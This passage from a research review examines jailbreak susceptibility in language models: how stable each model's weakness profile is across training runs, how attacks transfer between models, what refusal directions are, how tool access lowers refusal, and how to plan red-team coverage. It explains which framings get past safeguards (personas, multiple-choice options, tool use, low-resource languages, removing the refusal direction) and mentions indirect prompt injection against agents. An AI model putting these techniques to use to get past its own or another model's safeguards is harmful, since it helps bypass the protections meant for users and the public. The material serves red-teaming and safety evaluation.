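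|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between profiles | .984 | .811 | .779 |
| The same, after removing template and request effects | .946 | .421 | .365 |
| Correlation between rankings of 91 templates | .980 | .741 | .713 |
| A prompt that works nine times in ten on one model does so on the other | 75% | 61% | 59% |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points is reversed on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

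Repeating pretraining on the same text changes the profile far more than repeating post-training does, and also changing the text adds little further change. The three correlations were in the same order in all 25 recipes.

These correlations are calculated across prompts, whereas most correlations in the trait debate are calculated across people or models. A correlation of .779 between models trained on different text therefore mainly means that some prompts work well against almost every model and others work poorly, which isn't evidence of a general trait. It also doesn't reflect how often each model fails overall, since adding ten points to all of a model's failure rates would leave its correlations unchanged.

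If the profiles all vary by about the same amount, the three correlations imply that about 78 percent of the variation is common to all the models, 3 percent comes from the data recipe, 17 percent from the pretraining run and 2 percent from the order of the post-training examples. In the camp study, Mischel and Shoda subtracted the average for each situation before comparing profiles. Doing the same here removes the common 78 percent. What is left of the profiles then correlates at (.984 − .779)/(1 − .779) = .93 for two models from the same run, but at only .14 for two models from different runs of the same recipe.

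The children's profiles correlated at .47 at most, without a correction for noise. If testers collected 20 fresh responses per prompt from one of these models, its old and new remainders, also uncorrected, would correlate at about .79. A model's profile is thus considerably more stable than a child's, at least until someone retrains the model.

### Templates and the requests inside them

Part of the prompt set comes from HarmBench and combines 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates, which are reusable framings written by people. Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template was against each model and how readily the model answered each request, then subtracted both effects. The remainder is the model's extra weakness, if any, to a particular template paired with a particular request. For example, a model that is weak against comic sketches and bad at keeping birthday presents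 secret may be even weaker against comic sketches about birthday presents than those two weaknesses predict.

On these remainders, two models from the same run still correlate at .946, while models from two runs of the same recipe correlate at .421. The subtraction is strict because it also removes a model's weakness to a whole template, and those weaknesses differ between runs too. Each template's rate is an average over 5 to 24 prompts, which should cancel out oddities of individual prompts, yet the template rankings of two runs correlate at only .741.

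When two copies of a model differed only in their post-training seed, the same jailbreak template worked best on both in 67 percent of pairs. The figure fell to 27 percent when the copies came from different pretraining runs. A ranking of 91 attacks on one model is therefore partly specific to that training run.

Chang and colleagues took the 10 percent of prompts that worked best on one model and found that they worked only about 7 percent less often on a model from another run of the same training recipe. Complete reversals, in which a prompt works at least nine times in ten on one model and at most once in ten on the other, made up about 0.2 percent of cases. A red team can therefore reuse strong prompts on a new model with reasonable hope of finding failures, but it can't assume that prompts that failed before will fail again.

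### Accidents of training and choices of data

Much of a model's profile arises by chance, and little of it depends on the seed. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting values and the same order of text. The three models' profiles correlated with one another at .844 on average, compared with .814 for models with different seeds. The same-seed runs diverged because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which creates tiny rounding differences that grow during training.

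How often a model fails depends more on its data. The data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance in average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are uncertain (the interval for the recipe runs from 12 to 70 percent), and with a different classifier the recipe's share was 23 percent and the run's was 49. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order in 23 percent of cases, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

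WildGuard's mistakes could also have exaggerated the similarity between models from the same run, since these models give nearly identical responses and the classifier may repeat its errors on them. In one audit, WildGuard labelled 55 percent of responses as non-refusals, while people labelled 30 percent that way. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing WildGuard's labels. Models from the same run still agreed more than models from different runs, by .156 before correction for noise, compared with .203 using WildGuard's labels. The interval around the .156 estimate is wide (.036 to .294), so the effect is probably real but may be smaller than the headline numbers.

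The largest changes came from different safety data. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples used in the first stage of post-training with the same number from other public sources, then compared models from the same pretraining run before and after the change. Their profiles correlated at .558, well below the .81 for two different runs with the same safety data. The effect was concentrated in one source of prompts:

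| Models compared | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench templates |
|---|---|---|
| Same run, different safety data | .390 | .821 |
| Different runs, same safety data | .854 | .773 |

The original safety data included examples from WildJailbreak, a public jailbreak collection, and the replacement data didn't, so models trained on the original data had already seen prompts like those in the test. On the HarmBench templates, the pretraining run mattered somewhat more than the safety data. Plausibly, safety training influences which prompts break a model when its examples resemble the test prompts, and chance differences in pretraining influence this otherwise. This is still a hypothesis, because the comparison covers only one data recipe and three pretraining runs.

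The study's main claim, that a model's weaknesses depend more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data, holds only when the post-training stays fixed. A developer who changes the safety examples could alter those weaknesses more than one who repeats pretraining from scratch.

The text a model sees at the end of pretraining can matter too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run that ended on different text. After a first round of post-training on example answers, six branches were statistically indistinguishable from one that had ended on discussions of harmful scenarios. After the same training on preferences between answers, five of the six differed significantly from that branch in how they refused. So two models can look equally safe at one stage of training but respond differently to the next.

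### Whether frontier models have such profiles

Chang and colleagues also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. When they counted non-refusals, the difference between the same-run and different-run correlations was smaller at one billion parameters (.171) than at 150 million (.204) or 300 million (.211). But when they counted harmful answers, the difference grew from .064 at the smallest size to .165 at the largest. Neither trend can be extended to models hundreds of times larger. Frontier models also receive much more safety training, which could make their weaknesses more alike or leave fewer of them.

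Repeating the experiment at that scale would mean pretraining several frontier models on the same data. The available evidence instead comes from comparing finished models from different developers, which differ in many ways at once. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) developed 40 attacks against one open model and tried them unchanged on closed ones. Claude Opus refused 26 of them outright and Claude Sonnet refused 25, while the OpenAI and Google models each refused between zero and four. The models may be vulnerable to different prompts, but a general difference in strictness would explain these results just as well.

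In indirect prompt injection, a related problem, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 frontier models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so frontier models share some weaknesses. But 95 of the attacks that succeeded against an open Qwen model worked on none of the closed models. Participants could also adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another, so the competition may overstate how much the models' weaknesses overlap.

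In *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on weaker ones, while attacks developed on weaker models didn't necessarily work on stronger ones. A general scale of safety ability predicts this asymmetry. If each model only had its own particular weaknesses, transfer would be equally unreliable in both directions.

### When a jailbreak transfers

If models' weaknesses were entirely unrelated, a jailbreak's success on one model would not help predict its success on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes a jailbreak transfer. They applied 33 kinds of attack to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. They collected ten responses to each prompt from 20 open models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters.

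For every pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. They defined strength as the prompt's average harmfulness score over ten responses, and counted the prompt as successful if at least one of ten responses scored .5 or higher out of 1.

Angell and colleagues also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. Each model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts it treats as alike get similar numbers. For each of 10,000 harmless instructions, they found the 100 nearest neighbours within each model. Two models count as similar if their neighbours overlap a lot.

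Jailbreak transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it ranged from weak to strong between dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Some transfer between dissimilar models is expected, because a prompt that is strong against every model will transfer whether or not the models are similar.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, while also training it on its own refusals of harmful ones. Similarity rose from .28 to .42 in one of the three pairs. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model worked better on the imitated model after this training. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, but another explanation is possible. If the training made the imitating model harder to jailbreak,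 only unusually strong prompts would still count as strong on it, and those would work better on any model. Trying the same prompts on a third, unrelated model would distinguish the two explanations.

A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that jailbreaks asking a model to adopt a persona transfer far more often than those that disguise a request with a cipher. A cipher works only if the model can read it, so these attacks may depend on abilities that only some models have. For this reason alone, a study that uses mostly personas should find a more general susceptibility than one that uses mostly ciphers.

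### Prediction from models already tested

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used the failure rates of similar models to predict how often a new model will fail. They measured similarity using only what the models write. A separate program converts each response into numbers that capture its meaning, and two models are similar if they answer the same prompts in similar ways.

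The test used 79 models and 2,622 jailbreak prompts, repeatedly treating 50 models as known and 29 as new. The task was to identify the most susceptible quarter of the models. The maximum score was 1, and random guessing would get about .25. With only 50 prompts, combining the similarity method with the new model's own failure rate on those prompts scored .94, and with ten prompts it scored .84.

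At 50 prompts, however, similarity contributes little. The combination gives 84 percent of the weight to the failure rate on the 50 prompts, and similarity alone scores .87. A one-parameter IRT model also beat similarity alone once there were ten or more prompts. Similarity helps most when a tester has five prompts or fewer. It's a low-effort first guess at which models to examine more closely.

Helm and colleagues could use answers on one harm domain to predict failure rates on the others, and the choice of domain hardly mattered. Prompts classified as harmless worked about as well as a typical harmful domain. They take this to mean that the method detects a general "behavioral posture". But the harmless prompts came from a jailbreak benchmark, so many probably look suspicious. A model's willingness to answer such prompts is close to what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called refusal strictness.

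An experiment with defences fits that interpretation. Helm and colleagues searched for the example refusal that best protected a given model when placed before each request. These examples gave more protection to models that behaved similarly than to other models. But they also reduced the rate at which models answered harmless prompts from 73 to 41 percent, according to one judge, so much of what transferred was presumably a general reluctance to answer.

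All these predictions are about a model's average failure rate, so they are compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that models with similar averages can fail on different prompts.

### Models with equal ability and different failures

In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models with closely matched abilities still got different scores on many prompts. The 134 models form 8,911 pairs. In 41 of these pairs, a 40-prompt test could not tell the two models' abilities apart on any of the eight benchmarks. Of these matched pairs, 24 came from the same developer and 17 from different developers. The two models in a matched pair got different scores on a median of 1,052 of the 5,067 prompts. Across the whole sample, every pair differed on at least 284 prompts.

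The 1,052 differences are almost exactly what chance would produce. Two models that each had an independent 88 percent chance of passing every prompt would differ on 21 percent of the prompts (2 × .88 × .12), about the share observed. The count also includes noise from single responses. The quarter of TruthfulQA results that changed on repetition would make a model differ from itself on roughly 200 prompts.

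Better evidence of stable profiles is that researchers can recognise a model by its failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected fresh responses to 500 selected prompts from models offered online and matched each model to the earlier responses that agreed most with its new ones. They identified 13 of 14 distinct models correctly, which noise alone couldn't explain. An auditor could use this method to check whether a company has quietly replaced the model behind a service, even if the new model is equally safe on average.

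Chang and colleagues tried a harder task, identifying which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from after a new round of post-training. The profiles matched models to the right run every time, and 50 random prompts were enough in 98 percent of attempts. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run worked for only 24 of 50 models. With different safety data, all twelve models tested still matched their own runs using every prompt, but matches based on 50 prompts were right only 14 percent of the time. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity linked to refusal can also identify a model's family after fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model.

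### Profiles alongside a general trait

The numbers from Chang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a model's average failure rate helps to predict failures on single prompts. Average rates across the 150 models have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Once the general strength of each prompt is removed, a model's rates on individual prompts depart from its own average by about 16 points. Failures on two randomly chosen prompts would therefore correlate across models at about

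5²/(5² + 16²) = 25/281 = .09

That is lower than the correlation of .14 that Newcomb found among boys at camp, so for these models, a model's average failure rate is almost useless for predicting whether it will fail on a particular prompt.

The estimate applies to models with the same size, architecture and safety training, which differ little in overall safety. If average rates had a standard deviation of 20 points instead, as they might in a mixture of carefully and carelessly trained models, the same departures of 16 points would give a correlation of 400/656 = .61. Models can therefore differ in which prompts break them even when more varied samples show a strong general factor. Models with similar training differ mostly in which prompts work on them, so a general factor is most useful for telling a safe model from a much less safe one.

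A stable profile is something like the local traits that Doris attributes to people, but it explains even less. A child's history may explain why the child becomes aggressive when warned by adults, but a model's weakness for one template may come only from rounding errors in a particular training run. Testers can't infer such a weakness from the developer's data or methods, or from an earlier model built the same way. They have to test the finished model, and what they find may no longer hold the next time the safety data changes.

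## Causes inside the model and in the system around it

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how any one of them works. If all forty spoiler models kept secrets through the same single mechanism, and it worked equally well in each, the models wouldn't differ and there would be no factor to find. A strong general factor can also appear when no model has a general mechanism, for example if some developers train all their models' safeguards more carefully than other developers do.

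Finding a shared mechanism inside models therefore doesn't prove that it causes a general factor. But researchers can look inside models to identify which failures might have a common cause, then change the suspected cause and see which failures change.

### Refusal directions

While a language model processes a request, its internal activity at any point is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction, and a model tends to refuse when this pattern is strong. To test whether the pattern causes refusals, researchers weaken or strengthen it and see whether refusals change.

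*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one direction in the internal activations of each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This made it plausible that a model refuses requests about weapons and about fraud through the same final step.

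The step also seems to be shared between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful requests into 13 languages and tested models from several families. A direction measured in English controlled refusals in the other languages too, and so did directions measured in German, Chinese and Thai. Yet the models' ordinary behaviour varied enormously. The table gives the percentage of 572 harmful requests that three of the models answered:

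| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |

Llama was safer than Qwen in 11 of the 14 languages but less safe in Japanese, Korean and Yoruba. So the ranking of models can change between languages even when the same refusal direction works in all of them.

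Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to weak separation, meaning that harmful and harmless requests look more alike inside the model when they aren't in English. That can't be the whole explanation, at least by their measure. Llama separated the two better in Yoruba (.32) than in German (.22), but it answered only 3.5 percent of the harmful requests in German.

The evidence is more mixed for languages with very little training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Compliance somewhat overstates the danger, as the attack success rate in Belarusian was only 16 percent. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir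 and 43 percent in Tajik. The model could therefore refuse requests in Tajik, although it seldom did so without this intervention.

Refusal directions measured in Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even when applied in the same language. This is only weak evidence that the model has separate refusal mechanisms for these languages, because researchers have few refusals from which to measure a direction when a model answers nine in ten harmful requests.

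### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal, even in English. They searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for other patterns that control refusal and found several that were independent, meaning that changing one hardly affected how strongly the others were present. A model may not normally use a pattern that can control its refusals, but they also showed that the wording of a prompt could suppress one of the new patterns.

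In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, help with crime, requests that needed an ability the model lacked, and requests that left out essential information. Most pairs of directions scored between .4 and .6 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Strengthening almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which Joad and colleagues take as a sign of one shared control. But a change that makes a model refuse harmless requests as often as harmful ones shows little about how the model normally distinguishes them.

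Better evidence that different refusals share a component comes from breaking the model's activity into separate features. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one subject or style of refusal. This pattern resembles a general factor with narrower factors beneath it, but it describes one model's internals, not differences between models.

Refusals of harmful requests may have more in common with each other than refusals in general do. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests across different tasks, whereas the direction for mistaken refusals of harmless requests varied with the task. If so, a developer might reduce mistaken refusals without weakening the useful ones, even though strict models tend to refuse more requests of both kinds.

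Models from different families may also refuse for different reasons. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared four open models. In OLMo-3, refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm rather than the broader activity the model uses to judge right and wrong, whereas in Llama it responded to broad moral content. The full causal test covered only OLMo-3 and used 42 pairs of requests, so the contrast is tentative. If it holds, two models with the same safety ability could rely on different mechanisms, and a rewording that hides a request's harm but not its wrongness might jailbreak only one of them.

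### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model can fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise a request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Ignoring refusals of requests that it hasn't recognised, its rate of safe responses is

safe rate = share recognised × share of recognised requests refused

Suppose two spoiler models both refuse 95 percent of the requests they recognise as attempts to get a secret. Model A recognises 90 percent of attempts framed as comic sketches and 50 percent of those in Portuguese, while model B recognises 50 percent and 90 percent. A then fails on 14.5 percent of the sketches and 52.5 percent of the Portuguese requests, and B's failure rates are the reverse. The models have equally good refusal mechanisms but opposite weaknesses, because each framing triggers the mechanism more often in one model than in the other. If both models refused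 only 60 percent of the requests they recognised, A's failure rates would rise to 46 and 70 percent, and B's to 70 and 46 percent. Both models would then be more susceptible under both framings, but which model was weaker would still depend on the framing.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harm recognition and refusal separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using a different direction for each. When a successful attack gave the model a persona, the harm signal stayed strong but the refusal signal was weak. When it disguised the request as computer code, both signals were weak. When it reworded the request, the harm signal was weak but the refusal signal was active. The model still answered in that last case, so the two signals don't fully determine the response. However, the differences between attacks suggest why a model that resists personas might still answer a request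 disguised as code.

Models rarely refuse questions framed as multiple choice. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. Both models refused some of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. On open questions that Llama usually refused, its activity had a similarity of about .11 with the refusal direction. Adding answer options to the same questions reduced the similarity to about .035, close to the .03 for harmless requests.

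Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. When they suppressed parts of Llama that make answer letters more likely, the probability that it would start a refusal rose only from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. The effect was even weaker in Qwen, so competition is at most part of the explanation.

Unusual spelling can have a similar effect. According to *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), models can often recover the meaning of a request in an altered script without acting on it as they would in the usual script. When they did refuse such requests, the usual refusal direction accounted for the refusals in some cases but not others.

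### The same request with tools available

Giving a model tools, such as the ability to send messages or edit files, changes how readily it refuses. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools. The table gives the percentage that each model refused:

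| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |

Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Making the tools visible, with no instruction to use them, accounted for 23 to 62 percent of the drop, depending on the model. A system prompt that described the model as an agent, without providing any tools, had no consistent effect.

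The models still represented harm internally when they had tools. A harm signal measured in conversation also ranked harmful requests above harmless ones there, between 76 and 91 percent of the time, depending on the model. In conversation, most models refused even when this signal was fairly weak, but with tools they usually refused only when it passed a higher threshold. In item response theory terms, tools raise the difficulty of every request.

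Tools don't seem to have raised the threshold equally for all the models, which would have preserved their ranking. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused almost equally often in conversation, but when instructed to use the tools, one refused 10 percent of the requests and the other 78 percent. Across the eight models, the rankings in the first and last columns correlate at only .24, and with so few models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −.56 to .81. The correlation may also be low because seven of the models refused at least 89 percent of requests in conversation, so their refusal rates there differed little.

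The results support a shared ability to recognise harm, combined with a threshold that depends on both the model and the setting. They don't show where in training the difference arises. Rodríguez and colleagues also note that they detected compliance differently in the two settings, checking for tool calls in one and using a language model as the judge in the other, which may account for some of the gap.

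### Training as evidence about causes

If training that targets one thing reduces failures of many kinds, those failures probably share a cause. A correlation across models can't show this by itself.

Chua and colleagues trained their two models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together. The average success rate across four kinds of attack fell to less than a quarter of its original level in both models, and neither refused more harmless requests. This would be expected if jailbreaks often succeed because a model recognises a harmful request but doesn't refuse it. However, the training also rewarded explicit refusals of harmful requests, which could have produced part of the improvement.

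Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained models to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as one about insulting people, while disturbing the models' internal activity to push them towards agreeing. The training data included no harmful requests. In Qwen3 8B, attack success on HarmBench fell to nearly zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. In Mistral 7B, which had started with much less safety training, it fell by 82 percent on average.

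Surprisingly, a little training on a remote subject reduced harmful answers. One possible explanation is that being considerate and refusing harmful requests depend on some of the same internal activity, but Merzouk and colleagues didn't test whether the training changed the refusal direction. Several of the statements also concern treating people badly, so they aren't wholly unrelated to harm.

In their control experiments, training on reversed answers, shuffled answers or irrelevant traits such as artistic interests could also eventually lower attack success, though it severely reduced general ability. Some of the protection may therefore come from disrupting the model in almost any way. General reluctance also accounts for some of it, since Qwen's refusal rate for harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose from 53 to 66 percent. Another method, which trained directly on harmful requests,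 raised that rate to 99 percent, so reluctance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Even this broad treatment had uneven effects. In Mistral, attack success fell by 96 to 99 percent for three kinds of attack but only by 58 percent for direct requests and 66 percent for one method of rewording. The results aren't broken down by harm domain, so it's unclear whether resistance improved equally for weapons and fraud. A shared cause within each of three models is plausible, but these results don't establish whether it explains the differences between developers' models.

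### Failures confined to one subject

Uneven safety data can make a model weak in a single harm domain. A developer may collect thousands of examples of refusing weapons requests and very few about fraud. The same problem occurs on a larger scale across languages, and Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik probably reflect how little of either language was in the training data. Data can't explain every such weakness, since repeating a pretraining run on the same text also changes which jailbreak prompts succeed.

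A domain can also look unusually safe because models cannot do what its requests ask, as with the copyright requests in HarmBench. Joad and colleagues found that refusals for lack of ability are partly distinct inside the model from refusals of unsafe requests. When they weakened the direction for unsafe requests, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

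Missing knowledge doesn't explain all refusals in technical domains, though. Epifantsev and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice versions of open-ended questions. The models were about as accurate on questions they refused in open form as on questions they never refused, so they often withheld knowledge they had. If better training gives a model knowledge it lacked, its failure rate in that domain may rise even if its willingness to refuse doesn't change.

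### The model and the deployed system

People rarely use a model by itself. A deployed system may add instructions from the developer, tools, and filters that read requests or responses and block some of them. A filter may cover only one subject, since a narrow filter blocks fewer legitimate requests than a broad one. Developers have good reason to focus on biology, where a single bad answer could do far more damage than most.

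Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 percent of attacks about biology and 20 percent of attacks about fraud. Its developer then adds a filter that catches 95 percent of the unsafe answers about biology. The system's failure rate falls to 1 percent for biology and stays at 20 percent for fraud. The model itself is as susceptible as before, and anyone who runs it without the filter will still see a 20 percent failure rate on both topics.

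Such filters can hide a general trait. If each model in a large group has the same failure rate for biology as for fraud, the two rates correlate perfectly across models. Suppose these rates average 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a random half of the developers then add the biology filter, the correlation across the deployed systems drops to .44. By the cutoffs proposed earlier, that would count as a mixture of general and separate traits, even though the models themselves differ only in their general susceptibility.

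A filter that covers every subject can create a general factor even if the models' own weaknesses are unrelated, because systems with the filter would resist jailbreaks better on every subject than systems without it.

Tests of downloaded models measure the model under the tester's own settings, whereas tests through a developer's online service measure a system whose filters the tester may not be able to see. A study that combines the two kinds of test compares different things. Researchers need to test each model with the same instructions and tools, and without outside filters, to learn whether susceptibility is a trait of models. A buyer needs results for the complete system, and new ones whenever the developer changes a filter or adds a tool.

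## Planning red-team coverage

If a single factor explained nearly all the differences between models, a red team would need only a few well-chosen prompts to rank them.

### Short tests that rank models

In item response theory, the information that a prompt gives about a model's safety ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the model's chance of giving a safe response. At equal discrimination, a prompt that the model answers safely half the time gives about 13 times as much information as one that it answers safely 98 percent of the time. Tripling the discrimination multiplies the information by nine.

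A fixed short test uses prompts that are informative about most models. An adaptive test chooses each prompt based on the model's earlier responses, so a model that keeps a secret that is easy to keep gets a harder request next. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) introduced an adaptive method for capability tests.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 prompts for each of their three factors, 75 prompts in all, which is under 2 percent of their collection. They chose the prompts using three quarters of the models and checked the results on the rest:

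| Factor | Error compared with 25 random prompts | Rank correlation with full results, chosen prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 24% lower | .94 | .90 |
| Truthfulness | 15% lower | .83 | .67 |
| Contextual harm | 3% lower | .89 | .87 |

For two of the factors, random prompts do nearly as well as adaptively chosen ones, so most of the reduction in the number of prompts needed comes from redundancy in the benchmarks. Adaptive tests of about ten prompts estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random prompts, and ranked the models with rank correlations of .92 to .94. With 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

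*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports similar savings on six benchmarks. The table shows how many prompts an adaptive test needed before its ranking of models correlated at .90 with the full benchmark's:

| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number of random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | .91 | .73 |
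| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | .91 | .78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | .90 | .92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | .91 | .75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | .90 | .86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | .82 | .97 |

On SafetyBench, the adaptive test never reached .90 and did worse than random selection. One likely reason is that only 29 models had SafetyBench results. Ten were held back for checking, so the properties of more than 11,000 prompts had to be estimated from the other 19.

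A short test is also only as meaningful as the score it reproduces. With 25 adaptive prompts, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the ranking by a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard at .79. The figure rose to .96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three measured strictness.

### Why a good rank doesn't clear a model

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how badly it can fail, and a short test is poor evidence of that. AIR-Bench sorts its prompts into 314 risk categories, so a six-prompt test, which can rank models at .91, still leaves at least 308 of them untested.

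Choosing test prompts by how well they rank models can miss rare failures. A prompt that nearly every model refuses hardly helps to rank them, so a short test chosen this way leaves it out. But if 99 models refuse a weapons request and one answers it, the red team testing that one model needs to know.

Suppose ten harm domains and five framings make 50 cells. One model fails on 2 percent of attempts in every cell. Another always fails in one cell and never in the other 49. Both have an average attack success rate of 2 percent.

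If testers try ten random cells with 20 attempts each, they should see about four failures from the even model, with only a 2 percent chance of seeing none. The uneven model has an 80 percent chance of showing no failures, because the testers will probably miss its weak cell. The test will therefore most likely make the uneven model look safer.

An attacker who makes one attempt in each cell is certain to succeed at least once against the uneven model and has a 64 percent chance of doing so against the even one. The difference is larger if the attacker then returns to the uneven model's weak cell or tells others about it. The next thousand attempts there will all succeed, compared with about 20 of the next thousand against the even model.

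The even model isn't safe either, because someone who makes 228 attempts has a 99 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. That is too high if a single answer could help to build a weapon. The even model is also harder to repair, since no one filter or batch of training examples would cover all fifty cells. If ordinary users spread their requests evenly over the cells and never look for weaknesses, the two models will give them the same number of unsafe answers.

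Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only under a stated threat model, which specifies what counts as success, how often each harmful request comes up, and what resources the attacker has. An equally weighted average over fifty cells represents attackers who pick cells at random. If nine in ten attempts instead go to the uneven model's weak cell, the attack success rate against the same model is 90 percent.

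### Covering fifty cells with ten

A red team that can test only ten cells should still choose them carefully. It can test each domain once and each framing twice, for example by using direct requests for domains 1 and 2, fiction for domains 3 and 4, and so on. Any weakness that affects a whole domain or a whole framing will then be present in at least one tested cell. Ten cells drawn at random would miss a given domain 31 percent of the time and a given framing 8 percent of the time.

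Testers can miss a weakness even when they test the cells it affects. Suppose a weakness causes failures on 10 percent of attempts, and testers make 20 attempts per cell. If the weakness covers a domain, which gets 20 attempts, they have an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it covers a framing, which gets 40, the chance rises to 99 percent.

Balance doesn't help with a weakness confined to one random cell. Ten tested cells out of fifty will miss it 80 percent of the time, however the testers arrange them:

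| Cells tested | Chance of missing a single weak cell | Chance of missing all of five weak cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 31% |
| 20 | 60% | 7% |
| 25 | 50% | 3% |
| 40 | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

Finding one of five weak cells is useful, but attackers can still exploit the other four. Testers can find more if they have some idea where to look, for instance from an earlier version of the model or from attacks that users have reported.

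For automated tests of single prompts, testing every cell is often more practical than sampling cells. If a model gives no unsafe responses in 149 attempts with separately drawn prompts, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in that cell is below 2 percent. Doing this for fifty cells takes 7,450 responses. Testers have to sample cells when each test needs human experts or a long conversation, or when there are more dimensions. Testing in ten languages turns fifty cells into 500, and testing both conversation and tool use doubles that to 1,000.

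With three dimensions, covering every pair is a useful compromise. A hundred of the 500 cells are enough to include every domain with every framing, every domain with every language, and every framing with every language. This plan would test for a weakness that affects football scores in Portuguese whatever the framing, but it would have an 80 percent chance of missing one that appears only when the request is also in the past tense.

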